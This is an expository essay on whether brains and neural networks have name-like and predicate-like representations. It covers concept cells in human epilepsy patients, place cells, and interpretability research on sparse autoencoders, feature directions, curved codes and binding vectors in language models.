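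The commentaries published with the paper disagreed about how much the evidence shows. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that people's actual thinking fits poorly with separate parts, roles independent of their fillers, and logical operators. He thinks the hypothesis describes how thinking ought to work. Hartshorne and colleagues agree that language-like representations are part of the best theory, but say that nobody can understand them apart from the other parts. In their reply, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) acknowledge that many specific empirical questions remain open.

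In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers distinguishes the claim that thoughts have structure from Fodor's further claim that thinking consists of computing with symbols. He rejects only the claim about computing, and notes that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend the one about structure. A system of activation patterns could therefore have names and predicates in their sense without computing with symbols. Their evidence also comes mostly from later stages of processing than those Clark described, so Clark may have been right that an itch on the foot has no word-like parts, even if the memory of a red square does.

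## Neurons tuned to individuals and to places: the evidence from brains

Most of the evidence about names and predicates in human vision has come from what people see, miss and remember, but in 2003 the linguist James Hurford looked for this division in the brain's anatomy. Neuroscientists had found that visual signals take two main routes from the back of the brain. The dorsal or "where" pathway runs up to the parietal lobe and helps direct the eyes and hands towards things. The ventral or "what" pathway runs down to the temporal lobe and helps identify things from properties such as their colour. Hearing seems to divide similarly.

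### Two pathways and four variables

Hurford proposed that the dorsal pathway supplies a variable and the ventral pathway supplies a predicate, which together make PREDICATE(x). Someone who looks at an orange frog would represent it as FROG(x) & ORANGE(x), where x is whatever has caught their attention. He estimated that the brain has about four such variables to assign temporarily to objects, close to the number of Pylyshyn's visual indexes.

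These variables are more like the word "that" than a name like "Kyoto". In *Ventral/dorsal, predicate/argument*, a reply to the commentaries on his article, Hurford explains that he left out names in the logician's sense because using them properly would require "Godlike omniscience". People and animals depend on their senses to recognise an individual again, and those can be fooled. He also saw nothing in animals' behaviour that requires a concept of a unique individual. For example, a cat that seems devoted to its owner may purr just as happily around a guest who feeds it.

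In *Comment on James R. Hurford, The neural basis of predicate-argument structure*, Dominey objected to Hurford's reliance on predicates that take only one name. Hurford would represent a man biting a dog as a list of a biting, a man who is an agent, and a dog that is a patient (the one acted on). If the dog is also chasing a cat, the list no longer shows who is doing what to whom, which is the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about John loving Mary while Bill hates Sally. Michael Arbib proposed writing agent(x, e), which ties the man, x, to the biting, e, but this is a two-place predicate. Hurford hoped to avoid two-place predicates by bracketing together everything that belongs to one event, though the brain would still need some way to do this grouping.

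Bruce Bridgeman objected that the two pathways can carry independent and even contradictory information, whereas a subject and its predicate belong together. Hurford accepted that the pathways can conflict, and had already discussed blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can point to things they say they can't see. The anatomy therefore doesn't explain what makes a particular x and a particular predicate parts of one claim. Motion is also a problem, because "is moving" is a predicate, yet the dorsal pathway plays a large part in detecting movement.

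Thomas Anastasio pointed out that neurons in the ventral pathway give graded responses, so their activity can't represent a yes-or-no judgement like APPLE(x). He suggested replacing it with the probability that x is an apple, given the sensory input. Hurford agreed, since the new formula still has an object and a predicate.

Arbib (2004) raised the most serious objection in *Predicates*. He argued that such formulas are an outsider's description of limited aspects of what a brain does, and that a frog or a monkey has no representations of this form to use. To answer him, Hurford would need to find something downstream that uses the two parts separately, like the consumers in Clark's account of the itch.

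### A cell for Halle Berry

Two years later, in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported cells in human patients that looked like the names Hurford had left out. They studied eight people whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their epilepsy. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for remembering events. In a first session, patients saw about 94 pictures of people, landmarks, animals and objects. For each picture that made at least one cell respond, the researchers then showed three to eight very different pictures of the same person or thing.

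The researchers recorded from 993 units, each of which was either one neuron or several that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures shown. Fifty-one units responded to different pictures of the same thing, which in 38 cases was a particular person. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. It also responded to the written words "Halle Berry". Eight of the 132 units responded both to an individual and to that individual's written name, and to no other name.

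A written name looks nothing like a face, so these cells can't have been responding to a shape or colour that all the stimuli shared. Their activity also reveals little about what the person looks like, just as the name "Feynman" doesn't describe Feynman. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that neurons in this region generally don't encode sensory detail, which the brain stores elsewhere.

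One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A unit in this patient's hippocampus responded to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". If the unit's activity refers to the opera house, the patient's brain applied the wrong name to the temple, which would be misreference. But the unit may instead respond to a certain style of architecture, in which case its response to the temple was not an error. The response to the words makes that less likely, though the words might have made the patient picture the building.

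The Halle Berry cell could be a name for Halle Berry, or it could be the predicate "is Halle Berry", which is true of only one person, as "even prime" is true of only one number. A cell that classifies whatever the patient is looking at would respond in the same way as a cell that works as a name. To tell the two apart, we would need to see the cell's activity combined with a description of her.

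Quian Quiroga and colleagues also doubted that any of these cells stands for only one thing. If a patient knew 10,000 people, places and objects, and each cell responded to exactly one of them, fewer than 1 per cent of cells should respond to any of 94 pictures. More than 13 per cent of the units did. Some units combine several neurons, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most cells respond to many things the researchers never showed.

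### Friends and co-stars

In some cases researchers have found a second person who activates the same cell. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston and also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both fought Sylvester Stallone's character in the *Rocky* films, but not to Stallone. A third responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!*

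The cell's responses to Lisa Kudrow count against calling it a name, because "Jennifer Aniston" doesn't refer to Kudrow. But perhaps Kudrow's face only reminded the patient of Aniston. "Laurel" makes many people think of Hardy, yet it refers only to Laurel. If Kudrow's face was just a reminder, the cell should respond later to Kudrow than to Aniston, since the reminder takes time. In a 2015 experiment, patients learned new pairings, and cells that had responded to the first item of a pair began responding to the second as well. In about half the cases, the new response was not detectably later than the old one, so the cell's own tuning seems to have changed. This change may require a lasting association, however. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* reports no permanent change in tuning when patients had to relate items only briefly and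 the relations kept changing.

A group of cells might still work as a name when no single cell does. If Aniston activates cells 1, 2 and 3 and Kudrow activates 3, 4 and 5, the whole pattern identifies the woman even though cell 3 is active for both. Overlapping touch neurons locate a touch in much the same way, and both codes can become ambiguous when they represent two things at once. When the patient thinks of both women, all five cells are active, including the full pattern for anyone whose cells are 2, 3 and 4.

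In 2025, Cao and colleagues proposed instead that many of these neurons respond to visual features that similar-looking faces share, which would make the neurons closer to predicates. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the experiment showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response, and that the responses came too late, at about 438 milliseconds, to be part of seeing. The timing doesn't settle the question, since a late response can still depend on how a face looks, and Quian Quiroga is defending his own account. But shared visual features can't explain why a cell responds to a written name.

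### Who "he" is

A pronoun is a harder test than a name because "he" refers to different people in different sentences. Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024), in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, analysed 307 units recorded from the hippocampus during 49 sessions. Dolan (2024), in *Concept cells and pronouns*, describes the task, which 22 epilepsy patients performed. The researchers first used pictures to find cells that responded to a particular person or character, such as Shrek. The patients then read pairs of sentences like "Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant. He ordered a drink", and answered a question about who had done what.

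Each set of sentences involved three characters, two of the same sex and one of the other. The researchers could therefore compare pronouns that referred to a cell's preferred character with pronouns that referred to someone else, whether or not the preferred character was in the story. The Shrek cell responded to "Shrek" and again to "he" when "he" meant Shrek, but not to "she". According to ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains*, the cell also didn't respond to "he" if the first sentence hadn't mentioned Shrek, so it was not simply responding to the word.

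Patients were more likely to answer the question wrongly when the cell responded only weakly to the pronoun. Some sentences were ambiguous. In one, Donald Trump and Shrek walk into a bar and "he" sits down, and patients chose which of them they had pictured sitting. The Shrek cell had responded more strongly to the name "Shrek" on trials where patients went on to choose Shrek. Their choice therefore seemed to depend partly on how strongly the first sentence had activated each character, whereas a written symbol has no degrees of activation.

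This is better evidence of a name than the pictures gave, because the pronoun refers back to the subject so that "ordered a drink" can apply to it. The experiment doesn't show how the brain links the ordering to Shrek. The sentences were also simple, since the characters' sex was enough to identify "he" in all but the ambiguous ones.

### The same person in two stories

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the parts of thoughts must be reusable, as words are. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether cells for individuals respond the same way in different stories. Nine patients learned four short stories, two about each of two people or places. In one, the narrator meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, and Chan compliments the narrator's shirt. Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two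 individuals while patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about its individual. The researchers could also record 22 of these units while patients retold the stories aloud, and none responded differently between stories.

They then trained a decoder on all the cells together, in case the story showed up only in the overall pattern. It identified the individual 84 per cent of the time and the story 46 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent for each. When it had to choose among all four stories, it was right 39 per cent of the time. A decoder that identified the individual 84 per cent of the time and then guessed between the two remaining stories would be right 42 per cent of the time.

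Other researchers have reported hippocampal neurons that are specific to one episode. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that this work compared learning with recall only once for each episode, and never used two episodes involving the same person. On the evidence so far, a neuron that responds to a person seems to respond the same way from story to story, as a reusable name should. But the patients could tell the stories apart, so something outside the recorded activity, or too subtle for the decoder, must have linked each person to the right story details, such as the waterfall and the shirt.

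### Where the animal is and where something else is

Hippocampal cells in rats and monkeys, by contrast, tend to change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. The best known are place cells, each of which fires when the animal moves through a particular spot. Quian Quiroga and colleagues noticed that place cells resemble the cells they studied, because both kinds are nearly silent most of the time and respond very selectively.

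By Strawson's test for telling subjects from predicates, a place cell is closer to a predicate, such as "is in the north corner", than to what Clark meant by a sensory name. The subject is always the rat, because a place cell marks where the animal itself is. A rat can't be in two corners at once, so place cells for different corners exclude one another, as red and green do. The test separates place cells from the owl's map of directions, which marks where a sound is. An owl can hear one sound on the left and another on the right, so two peaks in its map can both be correct.

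Some hippocampal cells mark the location of something other than the animal itself. In 2018, David Omer and colleagues reported cells in bats that fired according to where another bat was flying while the first bat watched from a perch. These cells don't need to indicate whose position they represent when only one other bat is in the room, but with two other bats, the brain would need some way to match each position to the right bat.

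Unlike Clark's sensory names, place cells can also become active when the animal is away from the place they represent, for instance during sleep. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* compares this reactivation with recordings from 1,415 human neurons. After patients learned a story, the cells for its people and things became active together in deep sleep, but not in the order of the story.

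### Joining patterns by timing

If the cell for a person stays the same in every story, the brain needs a way to attach different descriptions to it. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that cells representing features of the same thing fire at the same moments. Suppose the cells for "red" and "square" fire at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, while those for "green" and "circle" fire at 12, 37 and 62. A downstream cell that responds only to inputs arriving together, like those in the owl's auditory system, would respond to red with square but not to red with circle. The moment of firing has the same role as Hurford's x, because it marks which thing the features belong to without describing it. If the firing times for different things had to be about 6 milliseconds apart, each 25-millisecond cycle could represent four things.

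Klein and Kamp (2002), in *Individuals and Predication*, considered the idea confirmed by recordings from the visual cortex in 1988 and 1989. In one experiment, on cats, cells with separate receptive fields fired in synchrony when a single long bar crossed both fields, but not when two bars moved in opposite directions. Later tests went against the idea. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner showed monkeys two overlapping striped patterns, which can look like one moving surface or like two sliding past each other. Pairs of motion-sensitive neurons were no more synchronised when the patterns formed one surface than when they formed two. The following year, Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues reported that synchrony in monkeys' visual cortex was unrelated to which pieces of a curve belonged together, although the neurons' firing rates did reflect the grouping.

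Synchrony would be only part of an answer anyway, because someone can know for years that Mary is allergic to nuts without any cells firing in step all that time. Klein and Kamp therefore assign lasting knowledge to strengthened connections between neurons. They also argue that the brain represents individuals and categories in basically the same way, as linked groups of features. If so, when the cells for "Mary" and "sick" fire together, the timing treats the two symmetrically, as Smolensky's multiplication did, and doesn't mark Mary as the subject.

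Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded neurons in patients who compared pictures in different contexts. They found that separate groups of neurons represent the item and the context, and that coordinated activity between the groups supports memory for the two together. This division would explain how the same cell can represent a person across different stories.

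By Clark's standard, a pattern refers only if something downstream uses it to act on or think about the right thing. The responses to Halle Berry's pictures and written name don't meet that standard, and neither do the consistent responses across stories, because both show only what makes a cell fire. The pronoun experiment comes closest, because the cell's activity followed the person the sentence was about and predicted whether the reader would identify that person correctly. But a lapse in attention might both keep the Shrek cell from firing and lead to a wrong answer, without the first causing the second. The University of Bonn (2026) describes a suitable next step for the work on items and contexts, which is to disrupt the interaction between the two groups of neurons and see whether people then retrieve the wrong memory.

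## Feature directions in artificial networks as predicates, 2013 to 2026

Researchers can change a pattern in an artificial network directly and see how the output changes. A similar test would be very hard to do in a patient, for example by switching on a Shrek cell and checking whether the patient then takes "he" to mean Shrek. Much of the work on artificial networks concerns patterns that represent what something is like, and so might work as predicates.

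### From word arithmetic to sparse autoencoders

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained simple networks to predict words from nearby words. This gave every word a vector, and some relations between words matched differences between their vectors. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Rome". That difference works a little like the phrase "the capital of", since adding it to the vectors for other countries also tends to give their capitals.

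Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, set out the general view behind such results, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation vector x is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a feature's direction, with length 1, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current input. Most strengths are zero. A French report of a tennis match might have a strength of 3 for French, 2 for tennis, and 0 for cooking and algebra.

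There can be more directions than units. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied small networks that pack in extra features this way, which is called superposition. For example, two units can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0), tennis = (−0.5, 0.87), cookery = (−0.5, −0.87)

French text with a strength of 2 gives the vector (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so a reader that ignores negative numbers gets the right answer. If French and tennis both have a strength of 2, the vector is (1, 1.74) and the dot products are about 1, 1 and −2. The reader still finds the right features, but at half their strength. If all three features are equally strong, the sum is (0, 0) and the reader detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only while few features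 are active at once. A network with thousands of units can have a great many directions that barely interfere with one another.

In this example the first unit takes part in all three features, so watching it alone reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover the features. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, then multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds the results to approximate the original vector. Training favors accurate reconstruction with few active features, but doesn't specify which features to find. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

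Two groups reported in 2023 that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features in language models. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Labels like this can be too narrow, since other bridges can also activate that feature, as Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

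### Making Karl Popper younger

A direction that works as a predicate should appear with many subjects, as "crowded" does. It can come in degrees, just as some cities are more crowded than others. Strengthening it should change what the network outputs about a subject without changing which subject the output is about.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested this with years of birth. They asked Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, when each of 1,000 well-known people was born, and looked for directions in its activations that varied with the answers. They then asked about other people while adding different amounts of one direction to the activations around the person's name. The model correctly gives 1902 for the philosopher Karl Popper. With one of the directions, its answers changed as follows:

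| Strength of the edit | Year of birth the model gave |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1957 |
| 0.7 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 2012 |

Of the six directions, this one gave the most orderly results. The direction most closely correlated with the answers controlled them less reliably, and at −0.4 it produced the year 1619. But the general effect was not limited to Popper. Heinzerling and Inui also tested 100 people they had not used to find the directions. The rank correlation between edit strength and year averaged 0.84 for these people, where 1 would mean that a stronger edit always gave a later year.

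These directions also pass part of Carnap and Strawson's test for predicates. A vector has only one strength along a given direction, so two years of birth encoded along the same direction exclude each other, as the colors red and green do. But the formula allows separate directions for red and green to both be strong, so a network that treats the two colors as incompatible has to learn to do so.

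It is less clear which predicate the year-of-birth direction corresponds to. Adding it also made the model give later years of death, with a correlation of 0.68. That may be reasonable, since people born later tend to die later, but edits also affected other properties. In the larger of two versions of Llama 2, Heinzerling and Inui found an average correlation of 0.85 for the property they meant to change and 0.58 for the others, compared with 0.65 and 0.53 in the smaller version. They suggest that the smaller model may use some of the same directions for high and low numbers in general, with the context determining what the number measures. In that case the direction is more like "high" than "born late", since what "high" measures depends on whether it describes a mountain or a temperature.

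A successful edit can also mislead about how the network normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a problem that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues identified. Suppose that one unit is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but nothing later in the network uses it. A second unit is always 0, but would make the output French if it rose. The strength along the direction (0.71, 0.71) is then 0.71 for French and −0.71 for English, so a probe would find it. Copying the French strength into an English run adds (1, 1), which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output becomes French, but only because the edit has activated a unit that no real text activates. The orderly sequence of Popper's birth years doesn't rule out this problem.

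A direction also differs from a predicate, which is true of some things and not of others. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) argues that a direction by itself doesn't specify a concept. In practice, researchers work out what a feature represents from the examples that activate it, much as logicians associate a predicate with the set of things it is true of. If strength along the direction varies smoothly, which examples count as activating the feature depends on the threshold someone chooses.

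### Do the features form an alphabet?

A sparse autoencoder produces a finite list of features and represents each activation vector as a selection from that list. The list looks like the combinatorial alphabet that activation patterns seemed to lack, but it is the network's own only if it doesn't depend on which autoencoder someone trains.

Larger autoencoders often replace one feature with several, which researchers call feature splitting. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger autoencoder, that feature split into three, each for a different kind of base64 text. Splitting need not be a serious problem, since people can recognise the parts.

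Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a worse problem. In Google's Gemma 2, one feature was active on tokens beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" represented its first letter instead. This feature had only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off had a large effect on the model's answer about the first letter, but little effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the part that pointed towards "starts with S".

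This happens because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features. Since "short" always begins with S, one feature can represent both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It is as if "animal" were true of every animal except dogs, because "dog" already implies it. An inactive feature therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the information.

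Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the features these autoencoders find are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared autoencoders of different sizes for the same layer of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768. Adding features like these to the smaller autoencoder generally helped it rebuild the activations more accurately, so its original set was incomplete.

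They then trained another autoencoder on the learned directions themselves, to see whether those were sums of simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model chose the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. Breaking down a name's direction in this way resembles Frege and Russell's view that a name stands for a description, and it has the same weakness, which is that a description can fit more than one person. Max Planck, for example, was also a famous German scientist, and what distinguishes Einstein from him may lie in the variation that the parts did not account for.

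Large autoencoders can also fuse properties that the network represents separately. With three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square is described as blue and square. A larger autoencoder may learn nine features, one for each combination, because then only one has to be active at a time. Like the fused adverbs that adherents of the adverbial theory were tempted to use, these features hide the fact that a blue square is blue.

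Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that an alphabet may exist all the same. They prove that if every activation is an exact sum of a few features from a fixed list, and the features occur in enough combinations, then no other list is as efficient. Any shorter list needs at least twice as many features to describe some inputs. Their example is someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree in a field, this person would also need a word like "nosidewalk", so "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better words to choose.

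A second theorem implies that even an autoencoder too small to represent every feature should find the most common ones, and that larger autoencoders should keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had close matches in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for an older statistical method.

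Some features that split also recovered. For example, a feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized autoencoders but recovered its accuracy in the largest. The loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders use more features at a time, so some splitting probably comes from forcing them to use too few. In another case, a small autoencoder had a single feature that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest had separate features for these.

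This is the best evidence so far for something like an alphabet. The theorems assume that activations are sums of features from a fixed list, so only the tests can provide evidence that the list exists. Many features in those tests had no match, and the share was 41 to 74 per cent when the autoencoders were trained on different collections of text.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, report less encouraging results from hundreds of autoencoders. The features that contributed most to the activations tended to duplicate one another and to be the hardest to describe. In a typical autoencoder, ten of the thousands of features supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation, and in some autoencoders ten features supplied over 30 per cent. Most evaluations count every feature equally, which hides this pattern.

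Two surveys from autumn 2026 are cautious about how much researchers have established. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that a claim about linear features is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of a feature and the test data. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that some measures of how interpretable features are give similar scores to trained networks and networks with random weights. They also cite a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, in which a direction calculated from average activations scored 84.5 and a version that used an autoencoder scored 42.3, though the two methods acted on different layers. Researchers have found many directions that behave like predicates in some respects, but they haven't shown that a network draws them from one fixed list.

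### Days on a circle

Some properties may be hard to list because no single direction represents them. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is 51 degrees around the circle, at (0.62, 0.78), and seven steps lead back to Monday. Sunday is then as close to Monday as Tuesday is, whereas on a straight line it would be six steps away.

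Each day is still a weighted sum of two directions, as the formula requires, but the predicate "is Tuesday" corresponds to an angle in the plane they span. Neither direction represents a day or has an obvious meaning by itself.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for days, colours, ages and temperatures in Meta's Llama 3.1. They then gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. When the output depended on the value, word probabilities changed smoothly along the way. The curves therefore affect what the model does, and the model can respond to points between the named days.

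An autoencoder can represent a curve with a small group of features that are all active along its whole length, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders produce an untidy mixture of the two. Nothing in the curve determines where one stretch should end and the next begin. This would explain why two autoencoders can learn different features from the same network and both be accurate.

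It would also explain why strengthening a single feature often works badly. Adding twice Tuesday's vector to Monday's gives (2.24, 1.56), which is well outside the circle and still points between Monday and Tuesday. This account can be true of days and colours even if Peng and colleagues are right about other features, such as "rugby", which may be an item on a list rather than a point on a curve.

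### Counting characters to the end of a line

Unlike the year-of-birth direction, a curved code raises the question of whether it represents a place or a property, because curved codes can represent both. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, examines such a code in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When this model continues text with a fixed line width, it can break lines in the right places, although it receives only tokens. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model starts a new line. When the element is tin, the word brings the line to 46 and fits.

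Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that represent how many characters the line contains so far. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap and grow wider as the counts rise. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate the count, much as touch neurons that respond to overlapping areas of skin indicate a place on the arm. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells in the hippocampus.

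The average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct without making any of the vectors very long. A single direction whose strength rose with the count would be simpler, but either the activation for 150 would have to be enormously stronger than the one for 1, or 41 and 42 would be too close to tell apart.

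The model uses this code. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average value for another count, they could change whether the model broke the line. Removing that part made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

The model estimates how much room is left by comparing the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve. Some attention heads, which each carry out one attention calculation in a transformer, in effect rotate one curve relative to the other. A count then lines up with a slightly larger width, so their dot product is large when the line is nearly full. Before the rotation, the cosine between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it is close to 1 for the pairs that the head detects. Several heads detect different distances from the end of the line,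 and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the remaining space.

In this calculation, the count is a magnitude that describes the line as 42 characters long, so it works as a predicate. But "42" could also indicate a position, as in "look in column 42" of a table. A network would be using the code that way if it attached other information to position 42 and later used the position to retrieve it. The overlapping bands and the curve could be the same in both uses.

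Gurnee and colleagues note that similar rippled curves appear in other networks, in representations of colours and of the years of the twentieth century, and in the vectors that GPT-2 uses to mark each token's position in a text. A hue is a quality and a year can be a magnitude, whereas a position vector can help attention find a particular token, such as the previous one. In that role it works as an index, marking a token without describing what it contains. The format of a code therefore doesn't settle whether it works as a name or a predicate. That depends on what the rest of the network does with it, as Clark argued for the itch.

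### Properties without a subject

Suppose a vector represents a duck perched on a capybara, and an autoencoder correctly lists "duck", "capybara" and "perched on". Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a simple sum of features would be the same if the capybara were perched on the duck. The plus signs in the formula work like "and", and no term marks which object each property belongs to. Adding a feature for "above" wouldn't help, for the same reason that "hither" and "thither" didn't help with the colour schemes.

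Transformers partly avoid this by keeping a separate vector for each token. When Heinzerling and Inui added the year-of-birth direction at the tokens around Popper's name, the position of the edit helped determine whose birth year changed. But a single vector often has to carry information about several things, and the network then needs another way to attach each property to the right thing.

If a network marks which token a feature describes by transforming a vector before adding it, the list of features may not show this. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a network that adds information about the previous token to the current one, but rotates it first to keep the two separate. "Toxic" would then have one direction when it describes the current token and another when it describes the previous one. An autoencoder would probably list these as two unrelated features, although they are the same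 predicate with different subjects.

Active features don't always combine like words joined by "and". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding adjectives switched off between 20 and 60 per cent of the features that had been active on the noun, whereas a conjunction would have kept those features and added some for the adjective. The losses grew with each adjective.

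Some of these losses may be harmless. A feature for "word straight after 'a'" should switch off when "yellow" comes in between. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active at an earlier stage, so the model may already have used them. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because autoencoders designed to reduce it showed similar losses. Combining the separate lists of features for "yellow" and "shovel" doesn't predict the features for a yellow shovel.

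Even a perfect list of properties would not show which subject has which property. Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts, such as "Australia" and "hot", than propositions, such as "Australia is hot". He suggests combining autoencoders with methods for detecting which concepts the network has bound together.

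## Index vectors in language models as names, 2023 to 2026

To represent that Australia is hot and Norway is cold, a network needs something that ties each property to the right country. Language models contain vectors that do this. Researchers have given them several names, but "index vector" is a useful general term because each vector marks which item is meant rather than what it is like.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied these vectors with a simple task. A model is given a prompt stating that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and must output the city where Bob lives. Its weights may already encode that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the pairing of Bob with Thailand appears only in the prompt, so the model's activations must carry it.

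### Adding an index to a word

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the vector at each person or country in the text is a sum:

activation = content vector + index vector

The activation at "France" would be a vector for France plus an index vector that marks the first pair, and the activation at "Alice" would be a vector for Alice plus another index vector for that pair. People and countries have different index vectors for the same pair, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose index matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt called these indices binding IDs. Addition is enough here, without Smolensky's tensor products, because every word has its own vector.

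Averaging activations over many texts reveals the difference between two indices. A single activation isn't enough, because it mixes the index with the content. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the average activation of the second country minus that of the first. Any country can appear in either place, so the content cancels out and the difference between the indices remains.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with France = (5, 2), Thailand = (1, 4), first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). Adding each country's index to its content gives (6, 2) for the activation at "France" and (1, 5) for the one at "Thailand". The difference between the indices, second minus first, is (−1, 1). Adding it to (6, 2) gives (5, 3), which is France with the second index. Subtracting it from (1, 5) gives (2, 4), which is Thailand with the first. This swaps the countries' indices and leaves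 their content unchanged.

Feng and Steinhardt made this exchange in a version of Meta's first Llama model with 30 billion weights, and left the rest of the text's activations as they were. They could swap the indices of the two countries, of the two people, or of both. The table shows how often the model's answer fitted the original text:

| Indices swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
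|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A model guessing between the two countries would be right about half the time. Scores near zero therefore mean that the model reliably gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of indices restored the original pairs, as expected if the model relies only on which indices match. Vectors of the same length in random directions had no effect, with accuracy staying between 0.97 and 1.00.

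### Misreference produced to order

After a single swap, the model still has the right two people and the right two countries, and "France" still leads it to Paris, but it attaches each country to the wrong person. This is misreference, and the experimenters can produce it at will. The two single swaps cause it in different ways, as a waiter can write an order on the wrong table's slip or read the wrong slip when making up the bill.

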